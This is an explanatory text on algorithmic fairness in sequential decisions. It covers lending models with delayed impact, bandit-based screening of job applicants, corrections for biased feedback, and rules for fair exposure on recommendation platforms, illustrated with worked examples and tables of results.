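In this example, a bank has 400 applicants from group B and 100 from group A. Strong applicants repay 90% of the time and weak ones 50%. In group B, 70% of applicants are strong, compared with 20% in group A. On average, a loan to a strong applicant earns the bank 0.5 and raises the borrower's score by 52.5 points, while a loan to a weak applicant loses the bank 1.5 and lowers the borrower's score by 37.5 points.

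| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Bank's profit | Average change in A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20 | 280 | 150 | +10.5 |
| Equal approval rates | 70 | 280 | 75 | −8.25 |

Under the second policy, group A gets 50 more loans, all of them to weak applicants, and its average score falls. The bank could also equalize the rates by approving only 20% of group B, but it would then earn 50. If group A made up more than a quarter of all applicants, cutting B's rate would be more profitable, and A's average score would rise by 10.5 as before. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's rate would lower its average score, equal approval rates cause such a fall whenever the group is small enough. Unconstrained profit maximization never causes one, provided that the harm of a default relative to the benefit of a repayment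 is greater for the bank than for the borrower.

They then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, weighting the Black group as 18% of the population and the white group as 82%. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity changed it by about as much as profit maximization did. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it, because the bank lends to fewer people in both groups and the common approval rate stays below the level that would lower the Black group's average score.

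Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans, and if inequality within the disadvantaged group is high, it can lead to fewer loans than profit maximization would. If the bank systematically underestimates a group's scores, it already lends that group too little, so a fairness condition is more likely to help.

These results depend on the assumed score changes and on the assumption that a refusal does no harm. If the bank has a reliable model of outcomes, Liu and colleagues would prefer that it directly maximize the disadvantaged group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a related approach that trains a model to be as accurate as possible within explicit limits on delayed impact.

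### Fairness added up over time

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) extends the loan model to many steps. The state is the bank's estimate of a borrower's chance of repaying, stored as counts of repayments and defaults like those in Thompson sampling. A refusal also adds to the default count, because the applicant may turn to more expensive loans and become less able to repay. The paper's version of demographic parity compares the rates at which groups are offered loans over all steps, with later steps discounted.

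They simulated four policies, with some parameters fitted to credit-score data, and allowed a gap of at most 0.10 between the groups' long-run rates.

| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap in long-run rate of offers |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition, race ignored | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Equal rates, assuming applicants never change | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Equal rates, modelling how applicants change | 10.40 | 0.10 |
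| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Fairness reduced reward by about 0.3% under the policy that modelled change and by 4% under the policy that gave everyone the same chance. Most of the improvement came from having any fairness condition at all, but the policy that ignored change did not meet the limit. Wen and colleagues chose the harm from refusal and several other parameters by hand, so these figures are not predictions for a real bank. Their measure also counts every loan as a benefit, so it would count the 50 harmful loans in the earlier example as a gain for group A.

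A bank that does not know the transition probabilities could start by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which is fair whatever those probabilities are. It could then estimate them from the results and switch to a better policy. Wen and colleagues prove that regret over N borrowers grows no faster than $N^{2/3}$ if the first policy tries every action in every state often enough. This approach does not avoid the exponential delay in the 20-state chain, where random choice would put the algorithm in the last state only about once in 500,000 steps. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) also treat long-term fairness as a learning problem with unknown population dynamics. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, caution that such methods often need explicit fairness constraints or a lot of control over the environment.

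All of these methods require somebody to choose the fairness condition in advance. FAReL instead learns a set of policies that balance reward and several fairness measures differently, and the people responsible choose among them. It computes each measure over a sliding window of recent decisions. Cimpean and colleagues tested it on simulated card-fraud checks and simulated hiring, where an algorithm built a team of 100 from applicants modelled on the Belgian population.

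In the hiring test, an algorithm trained only for reward reached a reward of about 46.5, and policies trained this way already treated men and women nearly equally. Policies also trained on one group fairness measure and one measure of whether similar people got similar treatment scored 17 to 49 points lower. The best of them kept about 63% of the reward, which is hard to reconcile with the "minor loss" described in the paper's abstract. Reward conflicted most with the similar-treatment measures.

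Fairness can also depend on the length of the period over which it is measured. Cimpean and colleagues note that fairness over a long history does not guarantee fairness over a shorter period within it, or vice versa.

### Repayment that the lender never sees

The hiring simulator reveals whether each rejected applicant was qualified. A real lender never learns this about the people it refuses, so it may never correct an early mistake.

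Suppose a bank lends only to groups with a recorded repayment rate of at least 80%, and one group's true rate is 85%. If the bank has made 20 loans to that group, the recorded rate will fall below 80% by chance about one time in six. The bank then stops lending to the group and, like the greedy algorithm, never discovers its error. With 500 loans, the chance of this mistake would be about one in a thousand. A group that the bank has rarely served is therefore more likely to lose access, even if its members repay as often as everyone else.

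Lee and colleagues compared five lending policies on 20,000 simulated applicants, who arrived in quarterly batches. The baseline used a model trained on approved loans. Three others set aside a small share of decisions for applicants in the uncertain range. One chose them at random, one favored those more likely to repay, and one chose among those whose confidence intervals overlapped the cut-off. The fifth, counterfactual utility, also included the estimated results of refused loans in its training objective. None imposed a fairness condition.

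In the appendix's wider set of simulations, counterfactual utility was consistently the least profitable policy, and its gap in approval rates widened when a biased proxy replaced applicants' true resources. This contradicts the main text, which reports that the policy improved fairness at "little to no cost" in profit. One reason for the poor results may be that the training formula credits the bank with the expected profit on loans it refuses, whereas the paper's definition of utility counts refusing an applicant who would have repaid as a loss.

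In these simulations, exploration that favoured applicants who were more likely to repay earned the most in nearly every condition and tended to produce smaller gaps in approval rates than the baseline.

### When a measure taken at one moment misleads

Equal approval rates at every moment do not guarantee equal approval rates overall. Suppose a bank approves 80% of each of two groups in a good year and 20% in a bad year. Each group has 400 applicants over the two years, but 300 of group B's apply in the good year, compared with 100 of group A's. The bank approves 65% of group B and 35% of group A, although both groups had the same approval rate within each year. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) restates the usual measures as ratios of supply to demand that can cover a whole sequence. For demographic parity, the ratio is a group's total loans to its total applicants.

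Approval rates are also misleading when a loan can hurt the borrower. Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assume, a rule may harm borrowers if it extends lending to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, and small groups are most at risk. If refusals do most of the harm, approval rates are a better guide, but only when the lender adds them up over time.

Equal opportunity fails for a different reason. If a lender sees repayment only on its own loans, every known repayer in every group is someone it approved, even if it rejected many others who would have repaid. It can measure equal opportunity only by lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse, or by finding out whether those it refused repaid other lenders.

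Immediate reward is a poor measure of merit when a loan that loses money now makes the borrower profitable later. A measurement at one moment is enough only if decisions don't change later applicants, the mix of groups stays the same, and the lender learns the outcome for people it refuses. In credit, decisions usually do change later applicants, and lenders usually don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

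## Job applicants and the gains from exploring

An employer, like a lender, learns only about the people it selects, so if it interviews only the kinds of people it has hired before, it may never discover good candidates of other kinds. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used the records of a large American company to test a screening rule that seeks out unfamiliar applicants. The rule had no diversity target, yet it chose more than twice as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the company's recruiters did. The company would probably also have hired a larger share of the rule's choices than of the recruiters'.

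### Interviews as a contextual bandit

The company receives about 200 applications for each opening in fields such as financial analysis and data science. Recruiters reject 95% of applicants without meeting them. In bandit terms, each application is a context, and the two arms are interviewing the applicant and rejecting them. The reward for an interview is 1 if the applicant receives and accepts an offer and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the interview, and the reward for a rejection is 0.

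Most commercial screening software uses *supervised learning*, which fits a model to past outcomes and ranks new applicants by their predicted chance of success. Like the greedy algorithm, it does not explore. Li and colleagues compared it with a contextual version of UCB, which gives an applicant the score

$$\text{predicted chance of being hired} + 1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^{\top} V^{-1} (x-\bar{x})}$$

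where x lists the applicant's recorded features, such as degree, work history and ethnicity, $\bar{x}$ is the average of those features, and V records how much the features have varied among past interviewees. The second term is the *exploration bonus*. It is large for an applicant who differs from the average in a way that few past interviewees did.

Suppose the only feature is whether an applicant attended a community college, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees did. The exploration bonus is 0.27 for applicants who attended one and 0.01 for those who did not. After interviews with 150 more community-college applicants, their bonus falls to 0.13.

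The bonus covers every feature, so it does not single out minorities. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average, but small differences in score can matter a lot when a company interviews one applicant in twenty. Women gained less because the men in the data varied more in other ways, such as education and geography, and so received larger bonuses on average.

### Four ways to screen the same applicants

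The records cover 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Li and colleagues trained their models on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then applied them to the 39,947 later applicants. Each rule had to choose 2,275 people, the same number the recruiters had chosen. The updated model and the UCB rule processed the applicants 100 at a time and added new interview results to their data after each batch.

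An earlier version of the study, by Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), also tested a model trained once and never updated. The table shows both versions of the study because their models and estimation methods differ somewhat.

| Screening rule | Black or Hispanic, 2020 version | Hired, 2020 version | Black or Hispanic, 2025 version | Hired, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
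| Model trained once | about 2% | 15% | not tested | not tested |
| Updated model | about 5% | 30% | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 23% | 25% | 24.3% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of the people each rule chose to interview. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of all applicants. The hiring rate for recruiters comes from the records, while the rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose.

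### Estimating results for people who had no interview

Li and colleagues estimate these missing results from similar applicants who did have interviews. The 2020 version gives each person the average result of interviewees of the same race, gender and level of education. The later version uses *inverse propensity weighting*, which estimates the hiring rate as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{Y_i}{p(x_i)}$$

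where n is the number of people the algorithm chose and the sum covers those whom recruiters also interviewed. $Y_i$ is 1 if the company hired person i, and $p(x_i)$ is the estimated chance that recruiters would interview someone with that person's features.

For example, suppose an algorithm chooses 100 applicants. Sixty are of a kind that recruiters interview 10% of the time, and 40 are of a kind they interview half the time, so recruiters interviewed 6 of the first kind and 20 of the second. The company hired 3 of the 6 and 4 of the 20. Each hire of the first kind counts as ten and each of the second counts as two, which gives an estimated hiring rate of 38% for the algorithm's choices. With one fewer hire of the first kind, the estimate would be 28%. A few people whom recruiters rarely choose can therefore have a large effect on the result.

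The method also assumes that recruiters know nothing useful about an applicant beyond the recorded features. This is plausible here, since they never meet applicants at this stage and generally see no cover letters. But they do see the name of the university, while the data contain only its rank and region.

Li and colleagues tested the assumption using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom are much stricter than others. If recruiters had useful private knowledge, applicants who passed a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews than those who passed a lenient one, but they did not. This supports the assumption for borderline applicants, whom some recruiters accept and others reject. It is weaker evidence for applicants whom almost every recruiter would reject, and an algorithm that looks for unusual people may choose many of those.

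Two other comparisons avoid the weighting. The first uses only the 2,275 people who had interviews. The company hired about 20% of the quarter that UCB ranked highest and 18% of the quarter that the updated model ranked highest. It hired about 10% of the quarter that most resembled recruiters' usual choices. This supports the claim that both algorithms rank people better than recruiters do, but the comparison covers only people whom recruiters had already chosen to interview.

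The second comparison covers borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with above-median UCB scores and 6.3% of the rest. The gap favours UCB, but it could be due to chance because the estimates are imprecise.

### Whether diversity lowered the hiring rate

Fairness is certain to reduce reward only if the employer already picks the best people, and these recruiters did not. On the weighted estimates, UCB chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did and also found more people whom the company would hire. It would have needed only about 850 interviews to make the roughly 230 hires that the recruiters made from 2,275.

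Exploration does not explain all of this improvement, because the updated model, which does not explore, also did much better than the recruiters. Comparing UCB with the updated model isolates the effect of exploration, and the results are mixed. The weighted estimates put UCB's hiring rate five percentage points lower, which means the updated model would have needed only about 720 interviews to produce 230 hires. Among people who actually had interviews, UCB did slightly better. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two algorithms over the 16 months. Exploration raised the Black and Hispanic share of interviews from 4% to 24% and reduced hires by somewhere between zero and about five per 100 interviews.

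Li and colleagues could show the long-run benefit of exploring only by simulation. They altered the records so that Black applicants became steadily better during 2018, until the company would have hired all of them. UCB soon detected the change, and by the end it selected almost only Black applicants. The updated model took much longer because it selected so few Black applicants for interviews that it had little data on their improvement. When White or Asian applicants improved instead, the updated model learned much faster because it was already selecting many of them.

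A quota lowered the estimated hiring rate much more. Li and colleagues required the updated model to choose people in proportion to the groups' shares of applicants, and the rate fell to about 10%. They attribute this to timing, because the quota forced the model to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100, however strong or weak the batch was, while UCB could choose several from one batch and none from the next. The drop is still surprisingly large, since the quota moved only about a sixth of interviews from one group to another overall. Some of the drop may be noise in the weighting.

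UCB can increase diversity without data on applicants' race. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of the algorithm's selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the hiring rate fell only slightly. Asian applicants gained most, with their share rising from 43% to 63%. They were common in the data, which had lowered their exploration bonuses. With race removed, their less common schools and jobs made them look more unusual.

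### When the gain disappears

Exploration benefits an employer only if it is uncertain about some applicants and will be hiring for long enough to use what it learns. Suppose a company hires 20% of the interviewees of a familiar kind. It thinks there is a one in four chance that it would hire 30% of an unfamiliar kind, and a three in four chance that it would hire only 10%. Its expected hiring rate for the unfamiliar kind is 15%, so a company that never explores will not interview them. Interviewing 100 of them instead of 100 familiar applicants loses five hires on average. But there is a one in four chance that the company learns it can make ten more hires in every later 100 interviews, an average gain of 2.5. On average, it therefore recovers the lost hires after about 200 further interviews.

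If the company already knew that the rate was 15%, it would learn nothing by interviewing the unfamiliar kind of applicant, and any rule requiring such interviews would lower the expected number of hires. Li and colleagues similarly note that supervised learning may do as well as UCB, or better, when the company has plenty of data and applicants do not change. This may be why the updated model did so well on the actual records.

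The gain could also shrink if many employers adopted the same rule. One company can find good candidates its rivals overlook, but if they all explore, they will compete for the same people.

The bonus shrinks over time, so the rule comes to rely on each group's record. In a longer version of the paper, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) also simulated a steady decline in the quality of Black or Hispanic applicants. UCB soon chose only a few of them, to keep learning. A quota would have maintained their share.

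In the actual records, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants chosen by UCB did not fall over the 16 months. This suggests that those who were interviewed did well enough for the algorithm to keep choosing applicants from these groups. However, the algorithm could add a result to its data only when recruiters had also interviewed the person, so it learned more slowly than it would in real use, and its exploration bonuses lasted longer.

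### When the reward is a biased judgement

The study counts an applicant as good if the company hired them, and managers make that decision partly by grading "cultural fit". If interviewers underrate Black candidates, the algorithm will underestimate their quality. UCB will still give these candidates interviews at first, but it will learn to reject them as the exploration bonus shrinks. Exploration corrects a lack of data about a group, but more data from the same biased interviewers will reinforce the error.

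Li and colleagues accept this and claim only that the algorithms serve the company's own criteria better. They also had job ratings for 180 people and promotion records for 233. Applicants who resembled recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get top ratings, and those with high UCB scores were more likely to win promotion. But the samples are small, they include only people the company hired, and ratings and promotions are also managers' judgements.

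Other researchers have tried to make the algorithm correct the bias. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, assume that evaluators add a fixed amount to the scores of one group and subtract it from those of the other. The bias then distorts comparisons between groups but not the ranking within each group. If two applicants from different groups have the same recorded features but average scores of 7 and 6, the gap of 1 is due to bias.

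Estimating this bias can greatly reduce reward. Suppose the strongest applicant in one group has a doctorate and the strongest in the other has ten years' experience. The gap between their scores reflects both the bias and the difference in value between those qualifications, so the employer may have to pick weaker applicants with matching records to separate the two. Gaucher and colleagues show that ordinary algorithms can lose reward in proportion to T when they ignore the bias, and that correcting for it raises worst-case regret from about √T, the rate without bias, to about $T^{2/3}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be 464 instead of 100. If all the best options belong to one group, the correction adds little regret.

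Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, assume instead that the groups are equally good on average. Their algorithm estimates the difference in average reward between groups, adjusts the scores of the group affected by the bias, and then applies a UCB rule. Its regret, measured by true rewards, is also of order $T^{2/3}$. In simulations with ten arms, half of them in the disadvantaged group, the algorithm chose that group about half the time and had much lower true regret than a rule that first picked a group at random. It made similarly balanced choices in tests on household incomes and criminal risk scores, but the true rewards in those data are unknown, so the tests could not confirm that the correction was right.

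Both methods rely on an assumption that cannot be checked with the biased scores alone. Gaucher and colleagues' method will treat a real difference between groups as bias if the recorded features miss it, and Schumann and colleagues' method will treat a real difference between the groups' averages as bias. A less biased outcome, measured later, would help to check the assumption. Schumann and colleagues suggest comparing the interview with performance after a year of work, although the employer would have that information only for people it hired.

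The bias may also grow as the employer hires. In Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, new employees join the hiring committee and tend to prefer people like themselves. A group's observed reward is its true reward multiplied by a factor that rises with the group's share of past hires. Suppose the factor equals that share, and two groups have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. If the weaker group has 80% of past hires, its observed reward is 0.32, while the stronger group's is 0.12. UCB may then keep hiring from the weaker group, which raises that group's observed reward further. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB's regret can grow in proportion to T.

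They propose hiring from each group in turn until the data show clearly which one is better. With equal shares, the two groups in the example would have observed rewards of 0.3 and 0.2, which puts them in the right order. Taking turns resembles the equal chances that meritocratic fairness requires while an algorithm is learning, but here the purpose is to earn more reward. The regret grows only as log T, which Faw and colleagues prove is nearly the best possible, although it also increases with the number of groups. Equal turns would not remove a fixed prejudice of the kind Gaucher and colleagues study, because a group that interviewers always mark down would still look worse however often the employer hired from it.

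## Sellers and creators who compete for exposure

Online platforms choose which songs, products or videos to show, and sellers and creators depend on being seen. In a bandit model of this choice, each item is an arm, each display is a round and a click is the reward. If visitors click on song A 10% of the time and on song B 9% of the time, UCB would show B in about 2% of displays over a run of 10 million, and in about 0.3% over a run of 100 million. The musician behind B is nearly as popular as the one behind A but gets almost no exposure.

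The rule against favouring the weaker option still lets the platform show one item every time once that item is proven better. Researchers have proposed two other rules. One guarantees every item a minimum share of displays, and the other gives each item exposure in proportion to its merit.

### A guaranteed share of rounds

*Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (Li, Liu and Ji, 2019) requires each arm i to receive at least a fraction $r_i$ of the rounds in the long run. The algorithm can pick several arms at once, and some arms may be unavailable in some rounds. For each arm, it keeps a *virtual queue* that tracks how many rounds the arm is behind its required share. The queue grows by $r_i$ every round and falls by 1 whenever the algorithm picks the arm. The algorithm multiplies each available arm's UCB estimate by a constant, adds the arm's queue, and picks the arms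 with the highest totals. A larger constant increases reward, but the arms take longer to reach their required shares.

A long-run guarantee can leave an arm waiting for a long time. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, therefore apply the guarantee after every round t:

$$\lfloor r_i t \rfloor - N_{i,t} \le \alpha$$

Here $N_{i,t}$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked arm i, and α is the number of rounds by which an arm may fall behind its guarantee. If B has a 20% guarantee and α is 0, the platform must have shown B at least 20 times after 100 displays and 200 times after 1,000. If any arm is too far behind, the algorithm picks the one furthest behind. Otherwise it follows UCB or any other bandit algorithm. In a simulation with three arms, Li, Liu and Ji's algorithm fell behind on its guarantees before catching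 up, while this one met them throughout.

### What the guarantee costs

If an arm's expected reward is Δ below the best arm's, guaranteeing it a share r of rounds lowers the expected reward by rΔ per round. For song B, this is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 clicks per display, or 2,000 of the 100,000 clicks that A would get per million displays. Regret against always showing A therefore grows in proportion to T, however well the algorithm learns.

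Patil and colleagues simulated ten arms over a million rounds, guaranteeing each one 5% of the rounds. The best arm had a mean reward of 0.8, and the others ranged from 0.78 down to 0.70. Meeting these guarantees reduces the average reward per round by 0.027, or 3.4% of the best possible reward. A larger tolerance α reduces the total loss by only a fixed amount, because once an arm has fallen α rounds behind its guarantee, the platform must show it at the guaranteed rate. In the simulation, regret fell to the level of ordinary UCB only when α was so large that the guarantees no longer forced any extra rounds.

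Akash and Gajane (2026), in *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback*, give an upper limit on the loss. If a rule reserves a fraction c of all rounds, divides it equally among m arms, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss per round is at most

$$c\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

The proof is for a harder problem in which an opponent also influences the rewards. The loss reaches the limit when one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. In the ten-arm example c is 0.5, so the limit is 0.45. The actual loss is far smaller because the arms' rewards are so similar.

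### Why regret is measured against the best fair policy

Li, Liu and Ji and Patil and colleagues both compare their algorithms with the best policy that keeps the guarantee. Under a guarantee, ordinary regret grows in proportion to T even for an algorithm that knows every reward rate from the start, so its growth reveals little about learning. With α = 0, Patil and colleagues use

$$\sum_i \Delta_i \left( \mathbb{E}[N_{i,T}] - \lfloor r_i T \rfloor \right)$$

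which counts only the rounds that weaker arms receive beyond their guarantees. When the algorithm follows UCB, they prove that this regret eventually stops growing, because the guaranteed rounds supply all the exploration that UCB needs. For songs A and B, that happens after about 6.3 million displays, and the total is then at most 0.04 clicks. The bound leaves out the 2,000 clicks that the platform still loses in every million displays.

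A minimum share also doesn't depend on merit. In the ten-arm example, the best arm receives 55% of the rounds, while the second best, with a mean reward of 0.78, receives the same 5% as the worst. The rule counts displays regardless of who sees them, so a platform could meet B's guarantee by showing the song mostly to people who dislike its genre. Zhang and Wang point out that minimum-exposure rules can miss unfair treatment in contexts that rarely arise.

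### Exposure in proportion to merit

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, require each arm's exposure to be proportional to its merit. The fair probability of showing arm a is

$$\pi^{*}(a) = \frac{f(\mu_a)}{\sum_{a'} f(\mu_{a'})}$$

where $\mu_a$ is the arm's mean reward and f is the *merit function*, which turns a mean reward into a positive merit and rises with it.

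If displays are allocated in proportion to merit, and merit is the click rate, then item A with a click rate of 10% gets 52.6% of the displays and item B with 9% gets 47.4%. The overall click rate is 9.53%, so the platform loses 4.7% of the clicks that A alone would bring. If B's click rate were 2%, B would get 16.7% of the displays and the loss would be 13.3%. With two items, the loss never exceeds about 17%, because a much weaker item also gets much less exposure. With many items, the loss can be far larger. If one item has a click rate of 10% and 99 others have 2%, the best item gets only 4.8% of the displays, and the platform loses 76% of its clicks.

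Wang and colleagues track two regrets. *Reward regret* is the reward lost by comparison with the fair policy. *Fairness regret* works as it does for calibrated fairness, except that it counts excess exposure as well as shortfalls:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_a \left| \pi^{*}(a) - \pi_t(a) \right|$$

Fairness regret and reward regret are both necessary, because an unfair algorithm can earn more than the fair policy. Showing only A adds 0.95 to the fairness regret in every round but makes the reward regret negative.

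Wang and colleagues adapt both standard algorithms to this rule. FairX-UCB puts a confidence interval around each arm's average reward and looks for the combination of reward rates inside those intervals under which a fair policy would earn the most. It then computes the fair shares for that combination and picks an arm at random with those probabilities. Finding the best combination is a difficult optimisation problem. FairX-TS avoids it by drawing one possible reward rate per arm, as Thompson sampling does, and computing the shares from the draws.

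Ignoring logarithmic factors, both regrets grow no faster than √(KT) for K arms and T rounds. For fairness regret, this improves on the earlier bound for calibrated fairness, a special case of this rule.

To test the algorithms, Wang and colleagues used 2,417 records from a yeast dataset, each with one or more of 14 labels, which served as the arms. In each round, the algorithm picked a label and received a reward if a randomly drawn record had it. After 2,000 rounds, ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling gave many arms less than their fair exposure. After 2,000,000 rounds, they gave virtually all exposure to arm 11, although arm 12 was only slightly worse. The FairX algorithms converged to the fair shares.

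Wang and colleagues also replayed click records from Yahoo's news page, where a system had shown articles at random. The FairX algorithms still had low reward regret, but their fairness regret was harder to control because the articles' click rates changed over time.

### How much depends on the merit function

The platform chooses f, and this choice can matter more than the algorithm. The table shows B's share of displays and the clicks lost compared with showing only A, when A has a click rate of 10%.

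| Merit of an item with click rate μ | B at 9%: share | B at 9%: clicks lost | B at 2%: share | B at 2%: clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 47.4% | 4.7% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| μ² | 44.8% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| exp(4μ) | 49.0% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| exp(100μ) | 26.9% | 2.7% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

All four functions rank the items in the same order, and a platform could describe any of them as giving exposure in proportion to merit, but the weaker song's share ranges from 42% to almost nothing. A steep enough function produces the winner-takes-all result that the rule was meant to prevent.

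The same function can also produce larger differences in exposure when rewards vary more. Wang and colleagues used exp(4μ) in the yeast test, where rewards could vary widely, and exp(10μ) for the news articles, whose average click rate was only 3.6%. Under exp(10μ), an article with a 6% click rate gets only one and a half times the exposure of one with 2%.

The shape of f also affects how well an algorithm can learn to be fair. If f is very steep, two arms may deserve very different shares even when the data can't yet separate their rates. Wang and colleagues prove that, without a limit on steepness and a minimum level of merit, the fairness regret of any algorithm can grow in proportion to T.

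An item's merit can be based on what it adds to a group rather than only on its own click rate. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) does this for algorithms that pick several arms together. Suppose a page shows two of three items, each of which would draw 10 clicks alone. Two are near duplicates that draw only 10 clicks together, while either of them draws 20 with the third. Click rates alone would give all three the same exposure. Averaging what each item adds, alone and alongside another, would give the third item 40% of the exposure and the duplicates 30% each.

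Other approaches allocate exposure by a target set in advance instead of by merit. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) adds up each provider's exposure over all its items and users, then compares the totals with a target distribution that depends on the platform's objectives. Equal exposure is one possible target, but it may harm users. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives the example of recommending niche films to a general audience, which helps the films but makes the recommendations worse.

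### Guarantees for groups and merit within them

Guaranteeing every item a share of exposure becomes impractical when there are thousands of items. A platform could instead guarantee shares to groups, but it might then show only the best item in each group. Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits*, guarantee each group g at least a fraction $\beta_g$ of the rounds and divide each group's rounds among its arms in proportion to merit.

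Their algorithm, BF-UCB, first checks whether any group is behind on its guarantee. If so, it picks the group furthest behind. Otherwise, it picks the group with the highest optimistic estimate of average reward under fair shares. Within the chosen group, it picks an arm as FairX-UCB would. The regret against the best policy that meets both conditions has two parts. The first comes from giving weaker groups more rounds than their guarantees require. Each extra round loses the difference between that group's average reward under fair shares and the best group's. The second is the reward lost because the shares within the chosen group are not yet right. Total regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

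In one simulation, a majority group had 50 arms with mean rewards between 0.7 and 1, and a minority group had 10 arms with mean rewards between 0.5 and 0.8. Each group had a 40% guarantee, and merit equaled mean reward. These settings imply the following long-run averages.

| Rule | Reward per round | Minority group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best arm | 0.99 | 0% |
| Group guarantees only | 0.91 | 40% |
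| Merit-proportional exposure only | 0.83 | 13% |
| Both | 0.78 | 40% |

Allocating exposure by merit alone gives the minority group little exposure, mainly because the group has fewer arms. Meeting both conditions reduces the reward by about a fifth, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that BF-UCB causes no significant drop compared with UCB. The simulated algorithms ranked in the same order as in the table.

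### Whether people notice unequal shares

Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, tested a minimum-share rule on people paired online to play Tetris as a team. They analysed the answers of 282 people. In each of 30 turns, a version of UCB chose which player would place the next seven pieces, using the players' scores as rewards. It guaranteed each player 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns, depending on the pair.

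The weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% guarantee than with a 25% one, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three guarantees. With the 25% guarantee, weaker players rated the fairness of their own share at 3.97 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.82 for stronger players. Some participants thought it reasonable that the better player got more turns, since the goal was a high team score.

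Claure and colleagues found no significant difference in the team's score when turns were shared more equally, though they had expected it to fall. The median score was highest with equal turns. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they tried less hard. If so, an arm's reward depends on its exposure, and the formula rΔ overstates the reward lost to a guarantee. The evidence is limited because this was a short game with a shared goal, whereas sellers compete for income and usually cannot see how much exposure their rivals receive.

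### Exposure rules on two working platforms

Two companies have tested exposure rules on live recommenders. The first is Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for suitable viewers for each new video, rather than suitable videos for each viewer as an ordinary recommender does. It selects 200 users who are likely to respond with feedback that creators can see, such as likes or comments. The platform reserved 2% of all exposure for these matches.

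Testing such a rule is difficult because a video promoted to one group of users may also reach the comparison group. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore divided users and creators into groups and showed users only videos by creators in their own group. The first version of the system increased the number of new videos reaching 1,000 views by 11.7%, compared with a recommender that already favoured new videos. Four later versions each added to the gain. Since the system chose only 200 viewers per video, most of the extra views came from the ordinary recommender, which began recommending videos it would otherwise have missed.

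After 21 days, the final version had raised the number of creators posting each day by 2.9%. Chen, Liu and colleagues state that none of the tests reduced user activity or viewing time, but they give no figures, so the effect on viewers is unknown.

The second platform is Timee, a Japanese service for one-off shifts with more than seven million registered workers. Employers write a job template and post shifts from it, and workers who have saved the template receive a notification. The first worker to apply gets the shift. Timee's standard recommender shows workers the 16 templates they are most likely to save, using saves as a proxy reward for finding work. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, found that this recommender often promotes popular templates with few shifts to offer. In a simulation based on data from Hokkaido, the top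 tenth of templates received 36.7% of all recommendations.

They compared this recommender with three that limit each template's exposure. The first sets the same maximum for every template. The second sets the maximum in proportion to a score of 50 points for each place the employer recently posted plus 125 for each place left unfilled. This is the merit-proportional exposure formula with unmet demand in place of click rate. The third, called TEC, approximates the second and can run quickly on a large platform. It carries scores forward and subtracts points as a template receives recommendations, much like a virtual queue.

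| Recommender | Searching workers who found a shift | Posted places filled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.6% | 67.4% |
| Same maximum for all | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| Maximum based on demand | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| TEC | 70.0% | 82.2% |

In the simulation, limiting exposure increased the outcome that matters to workers, because the standard recommender was maximizing the wrong quantity. The two best rules concentrated exposure even more than the standard recommender did, but on different templates. Under TEC, templates that regularly posted shifts received about 36 recommendations a round and inactive ones about 3, while the standard recommender gave both kinds about 19. Templates offering only a few places filled a smaller share of them under the demand-based rules, so the gains went mainly to large employers.

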